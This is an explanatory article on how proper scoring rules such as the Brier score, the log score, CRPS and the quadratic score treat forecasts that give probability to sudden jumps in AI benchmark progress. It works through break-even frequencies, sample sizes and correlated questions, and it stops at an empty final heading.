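# Which scoring rules reward forecasters for taking sudden jumps in AI progress seriously

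## What is a forecast of a sudden jump, and what does a scoring rule do with it?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and its outcome into a number. The idea comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a rule for yes-or-no forecasts, such as a 70% chance of rain, under which forecasters could not expect to score better by stating a probability they didn't believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes how scoring rules then spread to economics, where researchers use them to find out what people believe, and to forecasting websites. Good Judgment Open scores its members with Brier's rule, and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one.

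People also forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) this way. A typical question asks what score the best AI system will reach by a given date on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The simplest answer extends the past trend. A forecaster who suspects that AI might jump well past the trend has to decide how much probability to give that jump, and the scoring rule affects how well that decision scores. All scores here are losses, so lower is better. Some authors and sites, including Metaculus, flip the sign so that higher is better.

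### Forecasts as distributions

A careful forecast of a quantity is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Forecasters can write it as a density or as a cumulative distribution. The density, f(x), is a curve that is higher where probability is more concentrated, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the outcome falls between them. The cumulative distribution, F(x), is the probability that the outcome is x or lower, so it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases.

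One example will serve throughout. The best AI system scores 7% on a benchmark, and the question asks for the best score a year later. The Trend forecast is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 13 and standard deviation 5, which puts about two thirds of its probability between 8 and 18. The Jump forecast puts 90% on that same bell curve and spreads the other 10% evenly from 40 to 100. (About half a percent of the bell curve lies below zero, where no score can fall. The example ignores this.)

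| Outcome | Trend density | Jump density | Trend cumulative | Jump cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.00025 | 0.00022 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 70 | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The Jump density has a second hump, separate from the main one. This hump is low and wide, but at an outcome of 50 the Jump density is more than ten billion times the Trend density. Because the two humps are separate, the cumulative curve stays flat at 0.90 from about 30 to 40, then rises slowly to 1. The mean of the Jump forecast is 18.7, which is typical of neither an ordinary year nor a year with a jump.

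Some people inside AI companies have described their timelines for human-level AI as bimodal, or two-humped, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on how fast AI systems are taking on longer tasks. They thought that either the current rapid build-up of computer chips would lead to human-level AI soon, or the build-up would run out and the wait would be long. The essay calls this "a bit overstated" but accepts the reasoning behind it.

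A forecaster can also allow for very large outcomes with a fat tail instead of a second hump. The upper tail of a normal distribution thins out at an accelerating rate. Under the Trend forecast, the chance of exceeding 28 is about 1 in 700, of exceeding 33 about 1 in 30,000, and of exceeding 38 about 1 in 3.5 million. A fat tail falls off far more slowly. In one standard form, a power law, each doubling of the outcome divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, say four. Fat tails matter most for quantities that have no ceiling, unlike benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 100. Examples include computing power and the length of the tasks an AI system can finish.

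### Telling a jump from fast progress

A jump here means an outcome, reached within the forecast period, that is far above what extending the past trend would give. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, offers a usable measure of "far above": years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years passed, so the jump measures 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged it a clear break from a well-formed trend.

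In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, one surprising data point counts as a jump, but after two in a row the researchers generally accept that a faster trend has begun and measure the third point against that trend. The measured size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve they fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier data better (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

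Recent AI progress shows both a change of pace and a sudden jump. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, brought a one-off jump in performance as well as a trend two to three times as steep. Forecasters can detect a change of pace fairly quickly. In simulated data, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) detected a doubling within two to three months. Forecasters can then build the new pace into their next trend forecast, but they can't do this for a jump that hasn't happened yet.

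In the running example, the old pace is six points a year. If that pace doubled, the score would reach 19, and the Trend forecaster already gives a 12% chance to 19 or more. Reaching 40, where the second hump starts, would require five and a half years of progress at the old pace in a single year.

### How often jumps happen

AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found that 32% of them contained at least one large, robust jump. Ten events produced these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the development of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were the largest jump by at least one measure, with roughly 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they offer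 these numbers only as a loose upper bound.

Nuño Sempere tried to remove that bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged that 12 of the 50 had seen a "big" discontinuity and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That comes to roughly one technology in ten, or about 0.1% a year. The method is quick and relies on one person's reading of encyclopedia entries, but it gives about the same yearly rate as the other survey, even though the cases were chosen quite differently.

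People disagree about whether AI is more prone to jumps than other technologies. The two AI trends in the AI Impacts survey, chess ratings up to 2018 and image recognition up to 2012, contained no jump of even ten years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument for putting the chance of a large jump in AI above the low base rate, but treats the question as open. Sempere gives a higher estimate for AI, perhaps a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, but admits to having no principled derivation. A commenter on Sempere's post objected that with enough hindsight and enough variables, almost any development looks continuous on some graph, even one that surprised nearly everybody. This objection is easy to answer when scoring forecasts, because the relevant trend is the one forecasters could see when they made the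 forecast.

These base rates don't determine how much probability the second hump in the example should get. At six points a year, a perfect score of 100 would be a jump of only 14.5 years, so a "large" jump in AI Impacts' sense is impossible on this benchmark, and a "moderate" one starts at a score of 73. Smaller jumps are presumably more common than the ones in the surveys, and they happen in AI too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts how forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated the next year's progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The 10% in the Jump forecast is an assumption, used here to show how each score treats it.

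### Proper and improper rules

A forecaster who wants a low loss will choose the report with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over all outcomes, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. A scoring rule is proper if the honest report always achieves that minimum, and strictly proper if no other report does. The property also holds for the average loss across many questions, which is what forecasters compete on.

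Take the yes-or-no question of whether a jump will happen. A forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The Brier score is the squared gap between p and the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. An obvious alternative is the plain absolute gap. The expected losses are:

Brier score: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Absolute error: q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

The expected Brier score is smallest when the reported probability p equals the forecaster's belief q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected absolute error is a straight line in p. When q is below one half, the line slopes upward, so the best report is p = 0. A forecaster who believes a jump has a 10% chance expects an absolute error of 0.18 if they report 10% and 0.10 if they report 0. Under the Brier score, the expected losses are 0.09 and 0.10, so the honest report is slightly better.

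Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a die. If forecasters are scored by the probability they gave to whatever happened, then someone asked about rolling a six does better on average by reporting 5% than by reporting the true 17%. Other natural-looking rules fail too. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that rewarding the density at the outcome leads forecasters to put too much probability on the most likely values. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) discusses an early attempt to improve on squared error by adding the forecast's variance as a penalty, under which forecasters do best by claiming no uncertainty at all. Each of these improper rules pushes forecasters toward overconfidence, and a small second hump is one of the first things they drop from their forecasts.

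### The four basic scores

In the table, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. All four rules are strictly proper, given mild technical conditions.

| Score | Loss | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −ln f(y), or −ln of the probability given to what happened | The loss depends only on the probability or density at the outcome itself, and it grows without limit as that approaches zero. |
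| Brier score | (p − y)² | The loss on a yes-or-no question lies between 0 and 1, so even total confidence in the wrong answer costs no more than 1. |
| Quadratic score | ∫ f(x)² dx − 2f(y) | A high density at the outcome lowers the loss, while the integral adds a penalty for concentrating probability anywhere. |
| CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) | ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx | The loss is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be x or lower?", added up over every threshold x. |

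A log score of 2 and a CRPS of 2 can't be compared, because the two losses are in different units. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome. If a forecaster names one number with certainty, the CRPS is the distance from that number to the outcome, so a forecast of 13 and an outcome of 50 give a loss of 37. More generally, the CRPS gives partial credit for probability close to the outcome, whereas the log score gives none for a hump that stops just short of it. The CRPS is a sum over thresholds, and the threshold-weighted CRPS counts some of them, such as those above 40, more than others.

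### What propriety leaves open

No proper rule rewards forecasters simply for putting probability on jumps. If the evidence supports a probability of 10%, reporting either 30% or 1% raises the expected loss under every strictly proper rule.

But propriety guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score, and hardly anyone forecasts the true distribution. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) point out in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the guarantee of honest forecasting holds, strictly speaking, only for a forecaster who knows that distribution for certain. Waghmare and Ziegel note that when all forecasters are somewhat wrong, different proper rules can rank them differently even with unlimited data. A rule's effect on jump forecasts therefore depends on how it scores forecasters who give jumps too much probability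 compared with those who give them too little.

Suppose scores of 40 or more occur in 3% of questions like the one in the example. The Jump forecaster's 10% is then too high, and the Trend forecaster's probability of about 3 in 100 million is too low. On the yes-or-no question of whether the score will reach 40, Trend has the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.030 against 0.034. The log score reverses the order, with 0.52 for Trend and 0.17 for Jump. The Brier score penalises the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities, and Trend misses by 3 percentage points while Jump misses by 7. The log score depends on the ratio between the probabilities, and Jump is too high by a factor of about three while Trend is too low by a factor of nearly a million.

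## On a yes-or-no question, what does each score charge for a jump that does not come?

When jumps occurred in 3% of cases, the Jump forecaster beat the Trend forecaster on the log score but lost on the Brier score. Under each rule, there is a frequency of jumps at which the two forecasters tie, and 3% lies between those two frequencies. A simpler example shows where these frequencies come from. Two forecasters answer yes-or-no questions about whether a jump will happen by a given date, such as whether an AI system will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One always says 1% and the other always says 10%. The table adds two more extreme forecasts, 0.1% and 0%.

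| Forecast | Brier loss, no jump | Brier loss, jump | Log loss, no jump | Log loss, jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

When no jump comes, a forecaster who said 10% loses more than one who said 1%, by 0.0099 under the Brier score and 0.095 under the log score. When a jump does come, the 10% forecaster loses less, by 0.170 under the Brier score and 2.30 under the log score. Only the ratios of these differences are comparable between the two rules. One jump offsets the 10% forecaster's extra losses on about 17 questions without a jump under the Brier score, and about 24 under the log score.

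### The break-even frequency

The break-even frequency is how often jumps must happen for the forecaster with more probability on them to have the lower average loss. Call the lower forecast p₁ and the higher one p₂. Let A be the extra loss of the higher forecaster when no jump comes, and B the extra loss of the lower forecaster when one does. If jumps happen with frequency q, the higher forecaster loses an extra (1 − q)A per question on average and saves qB. The two are level when

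q = A / (A + B)

Under the Brier score, A = p₂² − p₁² and B = (1 − p₁)² − (1 − p₂)². These add up to 2(p₂ − p₁), and A equals (p₂ − p₁)(p₂ + p₁), so the break-even frequency is (p₁ + p₂)/2, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Under the log score, A = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)) and B = ln(p₂/p₁), which gives

q = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)) / [ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)) + ln(p₂/p₁)]

| Forecasts compared | Break-even, Brier | Break-even, log |
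|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 2.2% |
| 0% and 10% | 5% | 0 |

Cutting a forecast from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the loss when no jump comes, because the forecaster had already put 99% on that outcome. The log loss falls by 0.009 and the Brier loss by 0.0001. If a jump does come, the log loss rises by 2.30, and by the same amount again with every further tenfold cut. The Brier loss rises from 0.980 to 0.998 and can never pass 1. A forecaster can therefore go from 1% to one in a million with almost no effect on the Brier break-even, while the log break-even keeps falling towards zero as the forecast shrinks.

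The same formulas explain the reversal between Trend and Jump. For their forecasts of a score of 40 or more, the break-even frequency of jumps is 5% under the Brier score and 0.7% under the log score. With jumps in 3% of cases, Jump therefore does worse than Trend on the Brier score but better on the log score.

Break-even frequencies describe long-run averages. Until the first jump comes, the forecaster who gives a jump the lower probability scores better under both rules, and someone who always says 0% has a perfect score.

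### How many questions it takes to tell the forecasters apart

Suppose 10% is the right probability. The 10% forecaster will eventually have the lower average loss, but a short run of questions may contain no jump. A common test is whether the gap in average loss exceeds two standard errors, where the standard error measures how far chance alone typically moves the average.

For a single question, the gap between the two losses takes only two values, −A without a jump and B with one. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give its mean and variance. Write b for the break-even frequency. The mean gap is then (q − b)(A + B) and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)) × (A + B). The factor A + B cancels when one is divided by the other, so the number of independent questions needed for an expected gap of two standard errors is

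n = 4q(1 − q) / (q − b)²

The choice of score affects the number of questions needed only through its break-even frequency. With q at 10%, the Brier score needs about 180 questions (0.36/0.045²). The log score needs about 100 (0.36/0.060²) because its break-even frequency is further from the true frequency.

If 1% is right, the Brier score has the advantage. The formula then gives about 20 questions for the Brier score and 45 for the log score, though it is only a rough guide at numbers this small, since 20 questions would usually contain no jump. The log score therefore takes fewer questions than the Brier score to expose a forecaster who gives jumps too little probability, but more to expose one who gives them too much.

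In a contest of 100 independent questions, a forecaster who always says 10% beats one who always says 1% if at least four jumps happen under the log score, or at least six under the Brier score. If the true rate is 10%, the 1% forecaster still wins 0.8% of the time under the log score and 5.8% under the Brier score. If the true rate is 1%, the 10% forecaster wins 1.8% of the time under the log score and 0.05% under the Brier score. With only 20 questions and a true rate of 10%, the 1% forecaster wins 12% of the time under the log score and 39% under the Brier score.

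Seismologists face the same problem with much smaller probabilities. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% for an earthquake in each of 10,000 cases, and declared a winner only when a 95% confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. When 0.1% was right, the log score identified the better forecast 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%, because the log score needed 12 earthquakes to favour the higher forecast and the Brier score needed 13. Nearly all the rest of the time, neither forecast won. When the lower forecast was right, both scores identified it 15% of the time. Even 10,000 cases were too few to separate the forecasts reliably, because they contained only about ten earthquakes at the higher rate.

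### Why AI questions count for less than they seem to

One hundred independent questions about AI jumps would be hard to find, because a single breakthrough in training methods could settle questions about mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning at once. In the extreme case, one hidden event decides every question in a set. The forecaster who says 1% then gets the better score on the whole set 90% of the time, even though the true probability is 10%, and adding questions does not change that percentage.

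Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate the problem using questions asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster who assumed that one candidate was certain to win, and answered accordingly, had a good chance of an excellent score without being an excellent forecaster.

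In most sets of questions, the outcomes are partly dependent. If ρ is the average correlation between outcomes, n questions carry as much information about the average as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses this formula for repeated answers from one AI model, but it holds for any equally correlated cases. The equivalent number of independent questions never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.05, 100 questions are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the limit is 20. At 0.2, 100 questions are equivalent to fewer than five. Even at 0.01, the limit is 100, which is below the 180 needed for the Brier score.

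Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI jumps. The nearest evidence, from comparisons between AI models, suggests strong dependence. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests taken by 591 models, according to *One Capability or Many?* (2026). But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, although some of its comparisons use as few as five models. These figures measure whether a model that is good at one thing is good at others. The right value of ρ depends instead on whether surprises arrive together, as they would if a model were unexpectedly good at everything.

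Analysts can at least avoid overstating the evidence by using the formulas for clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which allow for questions in the same group moving together. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of how well AI systems forecast, treats every question as independent in its tests. It acknowledges that this could make it too confident about differences between forecasters, but cites the variety of its topics as some reassurance. A set of only AI questions would lack that variety. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date each time, so that no single hidden event affects every period. This is slow for AI jumps. If a year of questions were worth five independent cases, and the years were independent of each other, collecting 100 cases would take 20 years.

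Forecasters can get feedback sooner if they are scored on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports that forecasters scored this way were as accurate as a group scored on real outcomes with a proper rule, and that both groups beat a control group. The method suits questions whose answers lie decades away. However, a forecaster who sees signs of a jump that the others have missed gets a better score by predicting their lower number.

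### Is the log score too harsh on small probabilities?

Under the log score, a forecaster who calls an event impossible when it has even a one-in-a-million chance has an infinite expected loss. That penalty seems out of proportion if the forecaster was right about everything else. Statisticians and economists have argued for decades about whether this is a flaw.

*Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998) makes a formal case for the quadratic rule, which on a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. It proves that only this rule, apart from changes of scale, has four particular properties. One of them, neutrality, requires that stating 1% when the truth is 10% add as much to the expected loss as stating 10% when the truth is 1%. Under the Brier score, both mistakes add 0.0081. Under the log score, the understatement adds 0.144 and the overstatement 0.071. Someone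 comparing two theories without knowing which is true might well prefer the Brier score, because the log score penalizes one of the two errors about twice as much as the other.

But because the Brier score is symmetric in percentage points, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a better average score than anyone who states more than twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) considers an event with a 10% chance and two forecasts, 0% and 25%. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125. Jewson finds this plainly wrong, since the first forecaster has ruled out something that happens one time in ten, while the second has given a lowish probability to a fairly unlikely event. Jewson recommends scoring forecasters by the likelihood instead, which is the probability they gave to everything that happened and ranks them exactly as the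 log score does. Jewson acknowledges that this objection to the Brier score appeals to intuition, and no proof could settle it.

Other arguments for the log score are weak on rare yes-or-no questions. The best known is that the log score depends only on the probability given to what happened. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* strengthens an old proof that no other proper rule has this property, but the proof applies only to questions with three or more possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the probability of one answer fixes the probability of the other, so the Brier score has this property too.

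Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, shows why the property can matter on questions with more than two answers. Over five years, 1,030 Stanford students took a multiple-choice exam on which they gave a probability to each of four answers. The quadratic rule sometimes gave a worse score to a student who had put more probability on the correct answer. On one question, switching from the log rule to the quadratic rule would have lowered a tenth of the class by at least 21% in rank. Bickel thought this would strike students as arbitrary and unfair. With two possible answers, all the rules Bickel compared rank forecasters identically on a single question, and their rankings can differ only when scores are averaged over several questions.

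Bickel's other argument concerns forecasters who dislike risk. They shade their reports towards 50% to avoid a very bad score, and Bickel found that over a wide range of beliefs they do so least under the log rule. The result reverses at small probabilities, where they slightly overstate the chance of a jump under both the quadratic and log rules, but more under the log rule. In one of Bickel's settings, the formulas imply that a cautious forecaster who believes a jump has a 1% chance would report about 1.5% under the quadratic rule and 1.8% under the log rule. At a belief of 10%, both reports are about 13%.

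Bickel also recounts a debate between Daniel Friedman and Robert Nau. Friedman argued in 1979 and 1983 that a good rule should reward reports for being close to the forecaster's true beliefs, by some ordinary measure of distance. The quadratic rule does this, and Friedman conjectured that the log rule does not. Nau replied in 1985 that the requirement added little beyond a consistency condition that was itself hard to justify.

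A more practical objection to the log score is that outcomes are sometimes recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1 to 5% when an AI-based search tool settled a set of forecasting questions. Suppose no jump ever happens, but the organisers wrongly record one on 3% of questions. A forecaster who always said 10% would then get a better log score than one who always said 0.1%, because the break-even between them is a recorded rate of 2.2%. Under the Brier score the break-even is about 5%, so the 0.1% forecaster, who was much closer to the truth, would still win. Rewarding very small probabilities is therefore only worthwhile if the records are more reliable than the forecasts.

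The Brier score also has the practical weakness that rare events hardly affect it. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but cuts the coin-toss loss from 0.25 to 0.15, scores better, with an average of about 0.10. The log score gives the rare events only modestly more weight. For a forecaster who knows only the base rates, the rare questions make up 22% of the total log loss, compared with 16% of the total Brier loss.

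Much of the dispute is about what the forecasts are for. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and consider the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. Jewson points out that someone who knows in advance which decision a forecast will inform can judge the forecast by the quality of that decision. For example, a company that would prepare for a jump at any probability above 5% would make the same decision at 1% as at 0.1%. But the same forecasts might later guide spending on a catastrophe, where a tenfold error could matter a great deal even though it would barely change the Brier score.

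### Advice for low-probability risks

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider risks to humanity's survival, many with probabilities below 1%. For such questions, they recommend replacing the Brier score with the log score because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities and better fits the field's priorities. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can recover under the Brier score, but never under the log score. The paper also recommends that forecasters break unlikely events into chains of more likely steps, and practise on simulated worlds where they can learn to tell probabilities below 1% apart.

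Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose penalising underestimates of catastrophic risk more heavily than a proper rule allows, which some researchers favour because missing a real threat is worse than a false alarm. They argue that the heavier penalty would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate and policymakers a reason to stop believing them. In their view, if policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, the answer is to educate them rather than change the forecasts. The greater harm of a missed catastrophe should be taken into account afterwards, when someone decides what to do about the forecast.

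They describe proper rules as treating underestimates and overestimates symmetrically. That is true in that neither error gives a better expected score than an honest report, but under the log score they recommend, the expected penalty for reporting a 10% chance as 1% is twice the penalty for reporting a 1% chance as 10%. The log score therefore gives them some of the asymmetry that the other researchers want, without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

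ForecastBench still ranks forecasters by a Brier score, though it now uses a rescaled version. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the rescaling in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because people found the original score hard to read. It leaves the order of forecasters unchanged, so rare events count for as little as before. Paleka and colleagues suggest reporting both the Brier and the log score, along with a check on whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If the two scores disagree about who forecast jumps better, the recorded frequency of jumps lies between the two break-even frequencies, where the choice of rule decides which forecaster scores better.

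## How do the scores treat a forecast with a second hump?

Many questions about AI progress ask for a number, such as the best benchmark score a year from now. A forecast's score then depends on how much probability the forecaster gives to a jump and where they put it. The Trend forecast is a bell curve with mean 13 and standard deviation 5. The Jump forecast keeps 90% of the probability on that curve and spreads the other 10% evenly from 40 to 100. The table gives the losses of both forecasts for a typical outcome, an outcome between the two humps, and a jump.

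| Score | Forecast | Outcome 13 | Outcome 30 | Outcome 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Trend | 2.53 | 8.31 | 29.9 |
| Log | Jump | 2.63 | 8.41 | 6.40 |
| CRPS | Trend | 1.17 | 14.2 | 34.2 |
| CRPS | Jump | 1.78 | 11.8 | 28.0 |
| Quadratic | Trend | −0.103 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Quadratic | Jump | −0.098 | 0.045 | 0.043 |

### Working out the losses

At an outcome of 13, Trend's density is 0.0798, so its log loss is −ln 0.0798 = 2.53. Jump's density is 90% of Trend's at every outcome below 40, where the second hump begins, so its loss there is higher by −ln 0.9 = 0.105. An outcome of 50 is 7.4 standard deviations above Trend's mean, which adds 7.4²/2 = 27.4 to Trend's loss and brings it to 29.9. Jump's density at 50 is 0.1/60 = 0.00167, so its loss is 6.40.

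For the CRPS, an equivalent formula that Gneiting and Raftery give is easier to use than the integral over thresholds. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome, then

CRPS = (average distance from X to y) − ½ (average distance from X to X′)

Two draws from the Trend curve are 5.64 apart on average, and the second term is half that, 2.82. A draw is on average 3.99 from an outcome of 13 and 37 from an outcome of 50. Subtracting 2.82 from each gives losses of 1.17 and 34.2.

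Two draws from the Jump forecast both come from the bell curve 81% of the time. They come from different humps 18% of the time and are then 57 apart on average. Both come from the second hump 1% of the time and are then 20 apart on average. The average distance between two draws is 15.03 overall. The loss is the forecast's average distance to the outcome minus half of that figure, or 7.51. For an outcome of 13, the average distance is 0.9 × 3.99 + 0.1 × 57 = 9.29, so the loss is 1.78. For an outcome of 50, it is 0.9 × 37 + 0.1 × 21.7 = 35.47, so the loss is 28.0.

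For the quadratic score, the integral of the squared density is 0.0564 for Trend. For Jump it is 0.0459, the sum of 0.81 × 0.0564 from the main hump and 0.1²/60 from the second. If the outcome is 13, subtracting twice the density there gives a score of −0.103 for Trend and −0.098 for Jump. If the outcome is 50, the amount to subtract is zero for Trend and 0.0033 for Jump.

Under all three scores, Jump does slightly worse at 13 and better at 50, but the ratio of gain to loss varies widely. Jump's gain at 50 is more than 200 times its extra loss at 13 under the log score, about 10 times under the CRPS and less than 3 times under the quadratic score. These ratios exaggerate the difference between the scores, because the CRPS and the quadratic score both penalize Jump more at 13 than they do on average when no jump comes. A fair comparison averages over all possible outcomes.

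### Break-even at half the probability of a jump

Under both the CRPS and the quadratic score, Jump beats Trend on average if jumps happen more than 5% of the time, which is half the probability Jump gives them. The proof is short. Write T for the Trend forecast, H for the second hump on its own, and p for the probability in the hump. Suppose jumps really happen with frequency q, that ordinary outcomes follow T, and that jumps land where H expects them to. The Jump forecast J and the true distribution G are then

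J = (1 − p)T + pH

G = (1 − q)T + qH

Subtracting gives each forecast's error:

T − G = q(T − H)

J − G = (q − p)(T − H)

Trend's and Jump's errors are both multiples of the difference between T and H. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under both scores, a forecast's expected loss exceeds the true distribution's by the squared distance between the two. For the CRPS, this distance is the squared gap between the cumulative distributions, added up over all values. The quadratic score uses densities instead. If D is the squared distance between T and H, Trend's expected excess loss is q²D and Jump's is (q − p)²D. They are equal when q = p/2.

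The shapes of the humps and the distance between them don't change the 5%, because they affect only D, which cancels. Converting the benchmark score to another scale wouldn't change it either, as long as the conversion preserved the order of outcomes. The proof also covers every other score in the CRPS's family, the kernel scores, because Waghmare and Ziegel show that their excess losses are all squared distances of this kind.

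The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so looking at a single threshold helps explain the result. At 35, between the humps, Trend gives practically no chance of a higher outcome and Jump gives 10%, so their expected Brier scores are equal if the true chance is 5%. Over all thresholds, Jump's CRPS is on average 0.44 worse than Trend's when there is no jump and 8.4 better when there is, so the gain from one jump offsets the losses from about 19 questions without one.

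The 5% break-even frequency is an average over where jumps land. The CRPS saving is 4.4 for a jump to 40 and 10.4 for a jump to 100, so the break-even frequency would be 9.1% if every jump landed on 40 and 4.1% if every jump landed on 100. A forecaster who overestimates the size of jumps therefore needs more of them to come out ahead. The quadratic saving is the same wherever in the second hump a jump lands, because the hump is flat.

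### The log score and empty regions

The log score has a far lower break-even frequency, and its excess loss is not a squared distance. If every jump landed on 50, Jump would beat Trend once jumps happened more than about 0.4% of the time. If jumps were spread evenly from 40 to 100, the threshold would fall to 0.16%, because Trend's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and Trend's mean.

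These percentages are tiny because the Trend forecaster put almost no probability in the region. If that forecaster moves 1% of the probability to the range from 40 to 100, the two forecasters compare under the log score as the 1% and 10% forecasters did on a yes-or-no question, wherever in the range the jump lands. The break-even frequency is again 4.0%.

| Break-even frequency of jumps | Trend leaves 40–100 empty | Trend keeps 1% there |
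|---|---|---|
| Log score, jumps to 50 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Log score, jumps spread over 40–100 | 0.16% | 4.0% |
| CRPS, jumps spread over 40–100 | 5% | 5.5% |
| Quadratic score, jumps spread over 40–100 | 5% | 5.5% |

The log score thus mainly penalizes putting almost no probability in the region. For an outcome of 50, putting 1% of the probability in the hump cuts Trend's log loss from 29.9 to 8.7, and raising that to 10% cuts it only to 6.4, so nine tenths of the benefit comes from the first percentage point. Once both forecasters put some probability in the region, the log score's break-even frequency is not far below that of the other two scores.

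The size of the penalty is easier to grasp as a bet. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, describes a gambler who stakes all their wealth on the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecast, so that differences in log score measure how fast the wealth grows. Suppose the gambler follows the Jump forecast and a bookmaker sets fair odds from the Trend forecast. The gambler loses 10% of their wealth on each ordinary question, but an outcome of 50 multiplies it about 16 billion times. If the bookmaker instead puts a 1% probability on the jump range, the gambler loses 9% on an ordinary question and a jump multiplies their wealth by ten. Du compares assigning an outcome zero probability to an insurer giving away cover.

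Contest organisers have sometimes limited the penalty. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* reports that the FluSight Challenge, an influenza forecasting contest, capped the log score's penalty at the equivalent of a loss of 10 here, which made the score improper. With that limit and one-point bins, the break-even frequency for jumps to 50 would rise from 0.4% to 2.8%. The limit would also discourage forecasters from reporting small humps. A forecaster who believed in a 0.1% chance of a jump, spread over 60 points, would have a loss of 11 on any of those points, which the limit would reduce to 10. Reporting no chance of a jump would give the same loss of 10 if the jump came and a slightly better score if it didn't. In this example, leaving the hump out gives a better expected score than reporting it honestly for any belief below about 0.7%.

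### Credit for a near miss

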